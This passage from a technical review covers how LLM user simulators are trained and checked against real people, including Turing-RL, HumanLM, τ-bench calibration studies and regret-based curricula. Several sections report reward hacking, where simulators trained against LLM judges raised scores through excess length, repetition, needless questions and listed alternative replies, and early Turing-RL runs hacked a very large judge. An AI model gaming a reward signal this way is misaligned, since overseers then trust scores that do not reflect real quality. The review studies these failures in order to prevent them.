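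The reward also penalizes unusual length, which is one of the easiest ways to exploit a judge. In chats, there is no penalty for a reply between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the real one. The penalty is 0.20 for a reply only 0.3 times as long and about 0.09 for one twice as long.

### Data and comparisons

The simulator is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on real replies, each preceded by a generated explanation of what might have led the user to write it. They then trained it with GRPO. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has about a thousand times as many parameters as UserLM-2.0's discriminator. With four replies sampled for each example, three passes through the 4,174 chat examples require about 50,000 judgments.

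The chats come from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Wang and colleagues used 1,288 of these people and held out 128 for testing. They also used comments by 1,282 Reddit users, and held out 102 of these users, from two forums that were not in the training data, for testing. For each user, they set aside a few conversations or threads as the history. The simulator also gets a short description of the user's habits, which another model wrote from that history. (Someone could use the same information to impersonate the user.)

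The Turing-RL paper compared its reward with two others, starting from the same fine-tuned model. One was a judge's score for similarity to the real reply, and the other was the log-probability the simulator assigned to the real reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the simulators' replies for humanness, using the same criteria as the training judge. Turing-RL scored highest on both datasets. The chat replies from one version averaged 4.26, which means Claude rated them slightly more human than the real ones.

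Content similarity was very low, about 5 out of 100 for chats, though the simulator trained for similarity did no better. A simulated user can apparently pass as a particular person and still be poor at predicting what that person will say next.

### The test with people

Wang and colleagues also recruited 360 people online. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies that user had written. This gave 600 judgments for each combination of simulator and dataset. The win rate is the share of judgments in which participants chose the simulated reply, shown here with 95% confidence intervals:

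| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues present the 0.57 win rate as Turing-RL's best result. But if the aim is for people to be unable to tell simulated replies from human ones, the ideal win rate is 0.50. At 0.57, anyone who knew about the bias could identify the human reply 57% of the time by choosing the one that looked less human.

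A simulator can get such a score by being too typical. Suppose 14% of real replies are odd, for example because they change the subject abruptly, and people always attribute odd replies to the machine. A simulator that never writes an odd reply wins every comparison against an odd real reply and half of the others, for a win rate of 0.14 + 0.43 = 0.57. In one of the published chat examples, the real user changes the subject while every model sticks to the previous message. If this pattern is general, Turing-RL's simulator is leaving out behaviour that an agent will have to deal with.

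On chat, the fine-tuned model was already about as hard to distinguish from humans as possible, and Turing-RL moved its score away from the ideal of 0.50. On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved the score, from 0.41 to 0.50, but the similarity reward did about as well. The results therefore support training with a judge on Reddit, but they don't show that judging humanness works better than judging similarity.

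The statistical evidence is also weaker for chat, where Turing-RL's lead has a p-value of 0.044 over fine-tuning and 0.022 over the similarity reward. A strict correction for the four comparisons that Wang and colleagues made would require 0.0125. Only Turing-RL's Reddit improvement over fine-tuning meets that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0095.

A win rate of 0.50 doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference. If people choose 60% of the simulated replies 70% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, the average is still 0.50. People are also not especially good discriminators. On 50 users from each dataset, Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as accurately as a majority vote of about six participants in most conditions.

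Wang and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to other conversations by running the chat simulators on 100 users from MS-TOD, a collection of task-oriented dialogues that continue over several sessions. Turing-RL got a humanness rating of 3.86, compared with 3.65 for the similarity reward and 3.27 for fine-tuning alone. Its similarity score was 0.319, almost the same as with the similarity reward (0.313) and well above fine-tuning alone (0.179). So some of the benefit transfers, although real replies still looked more human on average. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the simulated users achieved their goals.

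### Rewarding the probability of the real reply

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found that training with judge rewards worked much worse than training on the probability of what people actually said. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the next line in DailyDialog, a collection of short conversations that people wrote to represent everyday life. The same model served as the judge. It scored how close a reply was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it contained, rather than how human it seemed.

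The alternative was to maximise $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the real reply $y$ after the conversation $x$. Without reasoning, this is ordinary SFT. If the model first writes some reasoning $z$, the probability of the reply is an average over everything it might have thought, which is difficult to optimise directly. Gandhi and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p(y \mid x,z)] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{z}[p(y \mid x,z)] = \log p(y \mid x)$$

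The inequality holds because the average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 to the real reply, the left side is −1.61 and the right side is −1.39. Training on this bound makes the real reply more probable given the reasoning, and reinforces reasoning that made the real reply more probable.

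| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the models became worse at predicting people. Reasoning deepened this decline, although it helped when the reward was the probability of the real reply. The judge-trained models wrote long replies, repeated details, asked needless questions and sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these ways of raising the score, but the models learned others.

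The win rates come from two annotators and 100 examples per model, which is enough to show that judge training failed but not that reasoning improved on SFT. The annotators also judged which reply was more appropriate, not which one a particular user had written.

Log-probability is harder to exploit because the target is a fixed piece of human text, and a longer or more flattering reply doesn't make that text more probable. But like SFT, it is open to exposure bias. Predicting one line after a human-written history doesn't test for this.

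Wang and colleagues' log-probability baseline scored lower than both Turing-RL and the similarity reward in Sonnet 4.6's ratings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because Wang and colleagues left out the part of the objective that directly makes the real reply more probable, as training was more stable without it. Their baseline therefore learned only from how its reasoning affected that probability. They also didn't include the baseline in the test with people. Nobody has yet compared Turing-RL with the full method that Gandhi and colleagues used.

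### Rewarding what the user thinks

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to check whether the simulator has correctly inferred the user's state, which it describes under six headings: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. A customer might believe that the courier broke the kettle, feel mildly annoyed and communicate bluntly. In each training batch, the simulator writes descriptions under one of these headings, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, scores how well they fit the real reply. The judge also scores complete replies.

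Scoring emotion and stance separately makes the reward more informative. A single score for the whole reply might be the same whether the emotion or the stance was wrong, so the simulator wouldn't learn which to change. In these experiments, simulators trained with SFT matched users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

On six datasets, including news comments, book reviews and chats with assistants, HumanLM's replies matched the real ones an average of 16.3% better than the best alternative's. The improvement was only 4.3% for chats with assistants. All the scores were low, with HumanLM averaging 13.2 out of 100.

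Wu and colleagues then had 111 people reply to a Reddit post and compare their replies with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model's and 27.9% for that of a model trained only on scores for complete replies. Naturalness improved much less. About 77% of participants found HumanLM's reply at least quite natural, compared with 72% for the untrained model's, a difference of five people.

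HumanLM is thus better evidence that judges can help a simulator express the right opinions than that they can make it sound human. In Gul and colleagues' tests, only 1.4% of a HumanLM model's conversations passed as human, but that model was trained on Reddit discussions of personal problems, not on chats with an assistant. Wang and colleagues' similarity baseline doesn't show how HumanLM compares with Turing-RL either, because it scores only the complete reply and leaves out the descriptions of the user's state.

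### Why the judges failed in UserLM-2.0

Gul and colleagues cite Turing-RL as an example of using prompted judges to reward realism, and say their own results show that this harms naturalness. But the judges they tested were very different from the one in Turing-RL.

| | Turing-RL | UserLM-2.0's judge versions | Evidence that the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 397 billion parameters, detailed criteria | 9 billion parameters, a few examples | Indirect |
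| Real text for comparison | Always | In one of two versions | Partial |
| User's earlier conversations | Yes | No | None |
| Text to judge | One reply | Whole conversation | None |
| Cap on the reward | Yes | No | Early runs, without published figures |
| Length penalty | Yes | No | Indirect |
| Final test | People and Sonnet 4.6 | Trained discriminators and Pangram | No simulator has taken both |

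The quality of the judge is the most likely explanation. Gul and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning. Even with the best of ten prompts, it picked the real conversation from a pair only 71% of the time. Their other judge, which gave scores from 1 to 5, was off by 1.2 points on average. If real, fine-tuned and prompted conversations were equally common in that check, a judge that always answered 3 would have been off by at least 1.33, hardly worse. Reinforcement learning can exploit the many mistakes such a judge makes.

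Gandhi and colleagues provide some evidence that a larger judge would help, since the tricks that fooled their small judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. However, they did not train a model against Opus, and doing so might have produced tricks that work on it. They also found that Opus's ratings of style had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's, so a strong model isn't automatically a good judge of how people write. The early runs of Turing-RL produced reward hacking even with a judge of 397 billion parameters.

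Access to the real text can't explain the conflict by itself. One of Gul and colleagues' judges compared each simulated conversation with the real one, and training with it also failed. It did better than the judge that scored conversations from 1 to 5, so the comparison may have helped, but the prompts and the form of the reward differed too.

The user's history could plausibly help a judge more, because it shows how that person writes. When Wang and colleagues withheld the history from the simulator, its humanness scores barely changed. They always gave the history to the judge, so its value to the judge remains untested.

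Another reasonable guess is that single replies are easier to reward. Turing-RL's simulator always continues a recorded conversation, and the judge compares two replies to the same message. UserLM-2.0 has to continue from its own messages, so by the third turn the simulated and real conversations may be about different things. It also has to cover a list of requests and decide when to stop. The rewards for these tasks can't fully explain the worse results with judges, because the version with no naturalness reward had them too and did better. But they may have interacted badly with a weak judge.

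No published experiment compares Turing-RL with and without its cap or its length penalty. The cap at 5 has no equivalent for a judge that only picks one conversation from a pair, because its choice doesn't show how much the simulated one won by. The length penalty probably matters more, because excessive length was a problem with both UserLM-2.0's fixed discriminator and Gandhi and colleagues' judge. But Gandhi and colleagues' length reward only led to other ways of exploiting the judge, so a length penalty is unlikely to make a poor judge safe.

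The different tests may account for much of the disagreement. People could not tell Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned chat simulator from real users even before reinforcement learning, but UserLM-2.0-SFT did badly against a fresh discriminator. A discriminator trained on thousands of examples can pick up patterns that nobody would notice in ten pairs of replies, such as a narrow range of message lengths. Turing-RL's simulator might well fail that test too, and training a fresh discriminator on its replies would be an easy way to find out.

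## Tests against real people

The tests so far compare what simulated and human users write. Developers also need to know whether an agent that does well with simulated users will do well with people. Some researchers train agents with different simulators and have people compare the agents. Others give people and simulated users the same tasks and measure how often the same agent succeeds with each group. Researchers also make an agent worse and check whether simulated users react as people do.

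None of the simulators in these studies was trained against a discriminator, so the results are evidence about realism in general. They bear on adversarial training only as far as it makes simulators realistic in the ways that matter. The 2023 trial by Keizer and colleagues, by contrast, included agents trained with an adversarial simulator, which had at most a small advantage with people.

### Training with simulated users, working with people

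In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Their main simulators all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest version just prompted the model to play a user. A second took the user's opening message from a real conversation and prompted the model for the rest, and a third also gave the user a random personality, such as that of an impatient person or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, but it was trained to continue them on about 269,000 logged ChatGPT conversations.

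Each assistant practised in roughly 100,000 conversations of up to five user messages. Its reward came from two language models that scored its helpfulness from 0 to 10. These judges could read a summary of what the user wanted, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation for at least five messages. Counting a tie as half a win, people preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8). They preferred it to the assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1). The assistant trained with that prompted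 simulator did no better than the untrained one, at 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9).

Training with either simulator raised the assistant's score in simulation by about the same amount, but only the gain from the fine-tuned simulator carried over to people. Converted to a 100-point scale, the judges' scores rose from 68.5 to 88.5 when the assistant was trained and tested with the prompted simulator, and from 60.9 to 82.5 when it was trained and tested with the fine-tuned one.

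The lead with people is modest, since they still favoured the untrained assistant in about two comparisons out of five. It may also have little to do with how the simulator behaves. The fine-tuned simulator began every conversation with a real person's request, while the prompted simulator in the human trial wrote its own, so the assistants may have learned different things because they practised on different requests.

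In WildBench, the assistant writes the last reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and language models check that reply against a list of requirements specific to the conversation.

| How the assistant trained | Requirements met on WildBench | Win rate against untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate against untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | n/a | n/a |
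| Prompted simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted simulator, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted simulator, real opening messages and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator, real opening messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Single replies to recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

The fine-tuned simulator leads the simplest prompted one by 7.9 points on WildBench, and real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of those points. They probably also explain some of the preference that people showed. The rest of the lead must come from later messages, because the fine-tuned simulator still beats the prompted ones that had the same openings.

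The assistant in the last row of the table never talked to a simulator. It only practised writing the next reply in recorded conversations, yet it did as well on WildBench as the best simulator-trained assistant. WildBench favours this method because it tests the kind of reply the assistant practised. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than this one in all five cases, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. People didn't compare these two assistants. The trial is therefore good evidence that training with a poor simulator is wasted effort, but weaker evidence that training with a good one is worth the extra work over using recorded conversations.

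### Whether realism made the difference

The best evidence that the fine-tuned simulator helped because it was more like real users comes from comparing simulators of different sizes. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on real users' messages. The larger simulators were better at predicting human messages they hadn't trained on, and assistants trained with them met more of the requirements on WildBench (60.7% with the 7B simulator, 61.5% with the 14B and 64.8% with the 32B). Larger and newer models brought no significant improvement when the simulators were prompted instead of fine-tuned.

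The study also compared simulated messages with human ones on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to humans in meaning, message length and when they stopped tended to train better assistants. Word length and capitalisation didn't show this pattern, so a simulator can become more realistic in ways that don't improve the assistant. This is a concern for adversarial training because a discriminator can rely on capitalisation as much as on what users want or mean.

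Realism may also not be the only difference between the simulators. The fine-tuned one was harder to satisfy, and every assistant scored lower with it than with any of the prompted ones. The comparison doesn't rule out that an equally demanding but less realistic simulator would have trained the assistant just as well.

On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest prompted one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and wasn't statistically significant in maths or coding. People therefore tried the assistants on the kind of task where the simulator matters most, and the result may not extend to other kinds. Each simulator also trained only one assistant of this size, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs. Repeating the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant did give the same ranking on WildBench.

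An informative test of adversarial training would be to train one assistant with a fine-tuned simulator and another with the same simulator after it has been trained against a discriminator, then have people compare the two assistants. UserLM-2.0-SFT and UserLM-2.0 are such a pair of simulators. Suh and colleagues mention GAIL only as a direction for future work.

### Comparing success rates

A developer who uses simulated users only for testing has the simpler question of whether the agent succeeds as often with people as with simulated users. Two research groups answered it with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent looks up records and changes orders or bookings. An automatic check compares the final database with the expected one.

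In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the simulated user, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

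That looks like a small error, but it conceals larger ones that partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%. To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues averaged their sizes over the difficulty levels:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

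Here $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

Some of this error probably comes from how the tasks were selected. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and the task then counts as one where the agent never succeeds. A new set of simulated runs would give a higher rate for such tasks, just as the human conversations did. When the researchers reran the simulation with a prompt that limited politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The prompt may have caused some of these changes, but chance probably caused others.

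Task selection can't explain differences between groups of people, however, because all groups drew on the same 18 tasks:

| Users | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | n/a |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
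| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

On average, simulated users measured the agent's success almost exactly for speakers of Standard American English but overstated it by about 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

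The results for India, Kenya and Nigeria are less certain. Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries. Each country had only about 40 participants with four tasks each, or about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulator would have had a calibration error of around 8 points by chance.

Simulated users also gave a misleading picture of why the agent failed with real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. In the simulated failures, the agent alone was at fault 48.9% of the time and the user alone 40.0%, compared with 24.5% and 62.2% in the human ones. A shop that relied on the simulated failures would focus on fixing its agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, but conversations with real people more often fail because the customer misunderstands something or leaves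 out part of what they want.

### Does more human-like behaviour make the scores more accurate?

In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and tested 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

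Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who provide every detail at once, go along with the agent's mistakes and rarely get annoyed. In one returns task, a participant gave only his name and postcode, got an error, tried again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order he meant. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. Overall, 29.0% of human messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

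The four simulators trained specifically to imitate people, including UserLM-8b and a HumanLM model, instead made the agent succeed less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, since these models were also less human-like on most of the study's measures. UserLM-8b sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

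This seems to conflict with the training study, where a simulator fine-tuned on much the same kind of data as UserLM-8b worked best. But the tasks made very different demands, and a simulator can be realistic for one kind of conversation and useless for another. Someone who wants help with a blog post can ask for almost anything next, while a τ-bench customer has to give the right order number and keep to several conditions. Suh and colleagues themselves expected a simulator trained on open-ended chats to struggle with τ-bench.

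Zhou and colleagues' published figures also allow a rough check of whether more human-like simulators predict success more accurately. They gave each simulator four scores from 0 to 100 for how closely its average behaviour matched people's in communication style, information sharing, clarification and reaction to errors. They also calculated a calibration error much like the one above. Across the 16 simulators in their main results, the average of the four scores has a correlation of about −0.65 with the calibration error, so more human-like simulators tended to be more accurate. But this depends heavily on two specialised simulators that did badly on both measures. Among the 12 general-purpose models, the correlation is only about −0.2.

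GPT-4o had the smallest calibration error of the 16, at 9.6 points, but one of the lowest scores for communication style, at 31.5. When the researchers compared groups of participants with each other, the calibration error was 8.1 points and the style score was 87.4. Judged by calibration error, GPT-4o forecast the agent's success with people almost as well as another group of people would have, even though its style was much less like theirs. However, matching words and patterns is a crude way to measure behaviour, and a better measure might be more closely connected with success.

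Both research groups also tried to make simulated users more realistic by changing the prompt, with mixed results. Asking them to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving them a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

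Zhou and colleagues used the differences they had found to write a more ambitious prompt for GPT-5-mini, instructing the simulated user to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. The share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Correcting a simulator's most visible habits can evidently make it worse at predicting how well the agent will do.

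### Limits of the human baseline

The people in these studies were role-playing, with instructions about what to buy or return and none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that a language model judged to be good enough role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to remove people who were confused or careless, the remaining participants were clearer and more careful than real customers, and the gap between simulation and reality may be larger than measured.

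The automatic check of success is another weak point, because it often disagreed with participants. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the cases the check recorded as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those recorded as successes. Even a simulator that predicted the benchmark score perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to whether customers felt they had got what they wanted.

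Having the simulator rate the agent doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questionnaire as the participants. Its average answer was 1.11 steps higher than theirs on a three-step question about whether the agent seemed human. Its answers also showed more willingness to use the agent again, but were slightly less likely to mark the task as completed.

The most important limitation for developers is that people in each study talked to only one agent. The results show that a simulator can overstate that agent's success rate, but not whether it would pick the better of two agents. A simulator that added 10 points to every agent's success rate would still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In *DIAL*, Zhu and colleagues made a related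 check on their adversarially trained simulator and found a correlation between the rates at which problems arose with simulated and real users.

### Giving simulated users a worse agent

A simulator that is accurate for the current agent may be wrong about a later one, as in the earlier example where real customers leave after an error but simulated ones stay. *ConvApparel*, from Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google, tests for this with real people. They built two clothes-shopping assistants. The good one was helpful and searched the catalogue properly. The bad one subtly misread requests, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and used a deliberately weakened search.

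The 897 participants had 4,146 conversations, and a random 20% of tasks went to the bad agent without their knowledge. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and rated how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad agent and 0.06 with the good one, while average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad agent and 0.38 with the good one. Because the agents were assigned at random, these differences show how the same population reacts to worse service.

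Meshi and colleagues then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. Another also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at every turn. The third was fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, the two simulators that used human data were given only conversations with the good agent, and then talked to the bad one.

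According to the *ConvApparel* team's summary of the results, the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent. The other two expressed noticeably more frustration and rejected more recommendations, much as people had. Those two simulators had probably learned something about how shoppers respond to what they are offered, not just what shoppers usually write.

The team also trained a discriminator on human conversations and the output of various simulators. The human-likeness score is its estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a person. The discriminator is much like the general one that Gul and colleagues used to test UserLM-2.0, and none of the simulators had been trained against it. It classified nearly all simulated conversations as simulated, including those of the fine-tuned simulator, whose perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking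 distinguished it from people.

The score was therefore a poor guide to which simulators would adapt. A developer who accepted only simulators that could fool the discriminator would have rejected all three, including the two that reacted realistically. A discriminator can detect a simulated shopper by its perfect grammar even if it loses patience when a real shopper would. Small differences between the simulators' scores might still have matched how well they adapted, but three simulators are too few to establish a pattern.

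It is less clear how closely the simulators matched people's reactions, because a language model rated the simulated users' feelings. Such ratings changed in the same direction between the two agents as participants' own ratings, but by too much. The bad agent also tests only one kind of change. Training usually changes an agent in subtler ways, and a simulator that reacts to terrible service might not react to an agent that has become slightly too quick to recommend the most expensive coat.

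More human data would help with this. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a second dataset, ConvApparel-V2, for which paid participants followed the original procedure. With two datasets, developers can build a simulator on one group of people and test it on another, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The *ConvApparel* researchers don't yet know how realistic a simulator must be to train a shopping agent from scratch, so they want to train agents with their more realistic simulators and measure how well those agents do with people.

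## Making realistic users also useful practice

A simulator rewarded only for realism tends to match the real mix of users, including the many who are easy to help. An agent that can already help those users will learn little from more practice with them.

Suppose that 90% of the shop's customers are cooperative and 10% are confused, perhaps because they have mixed up two orders. The agent fails with 5% of the cooperative customers and 50% of the confused ones, so it fails with 9.5% overall. (All the numbers about the shop are invented.) It trains with GRPO on groups of eight conversations with the same customer, and each conversation earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. When all eight turn out the same way, every reward equals the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from that group. This happens in 66% of groups with a cooperative customer but in less than 1% of groups with a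 confused one. Once the agent fails with only 1% of cooperative customers, it will learn nothing from 92% of their groups.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this kind of limit with a solitaire version of Go. A single player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go. Each player's improvement then gives the other a new problem, which creates an auto-curriculum.

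The simulator and the discriminator give each other new problems in this way, but the agent isn't part of their contest. Even a contest that includes the agent can cycle through the same strategies, as Leibo and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. Angry customers might teach the shop's agent to apologise at length, and hurried ones might then teach it to be brief, after which it might struggle with angry customers again. For this reason, successful self-play, in which a program practises against versions of itself, generally includes a varied set of older versions. A shop could likewise keep old versions of its simulator for the agent to practise with.

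### Customers nobody could help

The simplest way to include the agent in the adversarial training is to reward the simulator whenever the agent fails. This works in Go because the rules decide who has won. In a conversation, the simulated customer can make any agent fail by refusing to give an order number, demanding a refund for a kettle bought from another shop or hanging up. The simulator gets the highest possible reward for such customers, but the agent learns nothing from them because all its replies fail equally.

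Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, ran into this problem with a program that built mazes for an agent to solve. When the builder earned reward for the agent's failures, it had an incentive to build mazes with no path to the goal. Their alternative, called PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The builder's reward is the regret,

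$$\text{regret} = U_2 - U_1$$

where $U_1$ is the reward of the agent that the developers want to train and $U_2$ is the reward of the second agent. An impossible maze now earns the builder nothing, because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more, the builder does best with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent learns to solve it, the builder has to find a harder one.

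Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one difficult maze and 18% at another. Agents trained with a builder that was rewarded when the agent failed succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded at either. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so only the larger differences are reliable. PAIRED guarantees that the first agent will minimise its worst-case regret only if training reaches an equilibrium, which it may never do.

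A second agent adds to the cost of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, avoid it by favouring tasks that the agent completes about half the time. They justify this with a short calculation. Let $r$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $p$ be the probability of success. A policy-gradient update that uses the average reward as its baseline is proportional to $r - p$. The average squared size of that factor is

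$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. The calculation assumes that the rest of the update has roughly the same size after a success as after a failure. The simulator's reward is then

$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}$$

where $\hat p$ is the success rate measured over several attempts and $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls on either side of one half.

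A large update isn't necessarily a useful one, however. A simulated customer who accepts or refuses help at random, whatever the agent does, also produces a success rate of one half. The updates are then as large as they can be, but they point in random directions and the agent gets no better. The table compares this customer with three others:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Second agent's success rate | Reward for failure | Regret | $p(1-p)$ |
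|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 95% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Confused | 50% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Never gives the order number | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts or refuses at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only regret distinguishes the random customer from the confused one, from whom the agent can learn, and how well it does so depends on how the trainer estimates it. Dennis and colleagues subtract the first agent's average reward from the second agent's best reward over several attempts. With four attempts, the random customer would score 0.44 on average, close to the confused customer's 0.50, because the second agent almost always gets lucky with the random customer at least once. For conversations, the trainer should compare the two agents' average rewards instead.

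Regret also misjudges some customers. It is zero for a customer who is difficult but not impossible if both agents always fail. It could be high for a customer who gives the order number as a riddle, which no real customer does, if the second agent is good at riddles. Regret can exclude impossible users, but the simulator needs something else to keep it realistic.

Fixing what simulated users want is one way to limit a search for difficult ones. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) searches for users who are difficult for an agent but keep their original goal. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, and its purpose is to test agents rather than train them. Keeping the goal fixed prevents a simulated customer from demanding something new whenever the agent is about to succeed, but it doesn't ensure that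 real customers behave the same way or do so equally often.

### Which customers appear, and how they behave

The shop could make practice harder without inventing any new behaviour by showing the agent confused customers more often. Let $p_k$ be the real share of customers of type $k$ and $f_k$ the agent's failure rate with them. A simple rule sets the simulated share $q_k$ to

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\,e^{f_k/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{f_j/\tau}}$$

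This mix maximises the average failure rate minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real mix, so a smaller $\tau$ lets the mix differ more from the real one. Failure is a reasonable measure of difficulty here because both types are real customers whom a better agent could help.

With $\tau = 0.5$, cooperative customers get a weight of $0.9 \times e^{0.1} = 0.995$ and confused ones $0.1 \times e^{1} = 0.272$. The confused share rises from 10% to about 21%. At $\tau = 0.1$ it would be 91%. The rule also adjusts as failure rates change. If training cuts them to 2% for cooperative customers and 10% for confused ones, the confused share at $\tau = 0.5$ falls to under 12%.

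Suppose that every simulated customer behaves exactly like a real customer of the same type. A discriminator given only the mixture can still detect the change, because confused customers are twice as common in simulation. If it can identify them, it does best by labelling them simulated and everyone else real, which is right 56% of the time. It gives a confused customer a 32% probability of being real and a cooperative one 53%. A realism reward based on these scores penalises the simulator for producing confused customers, even though they behave exactly like real ones.

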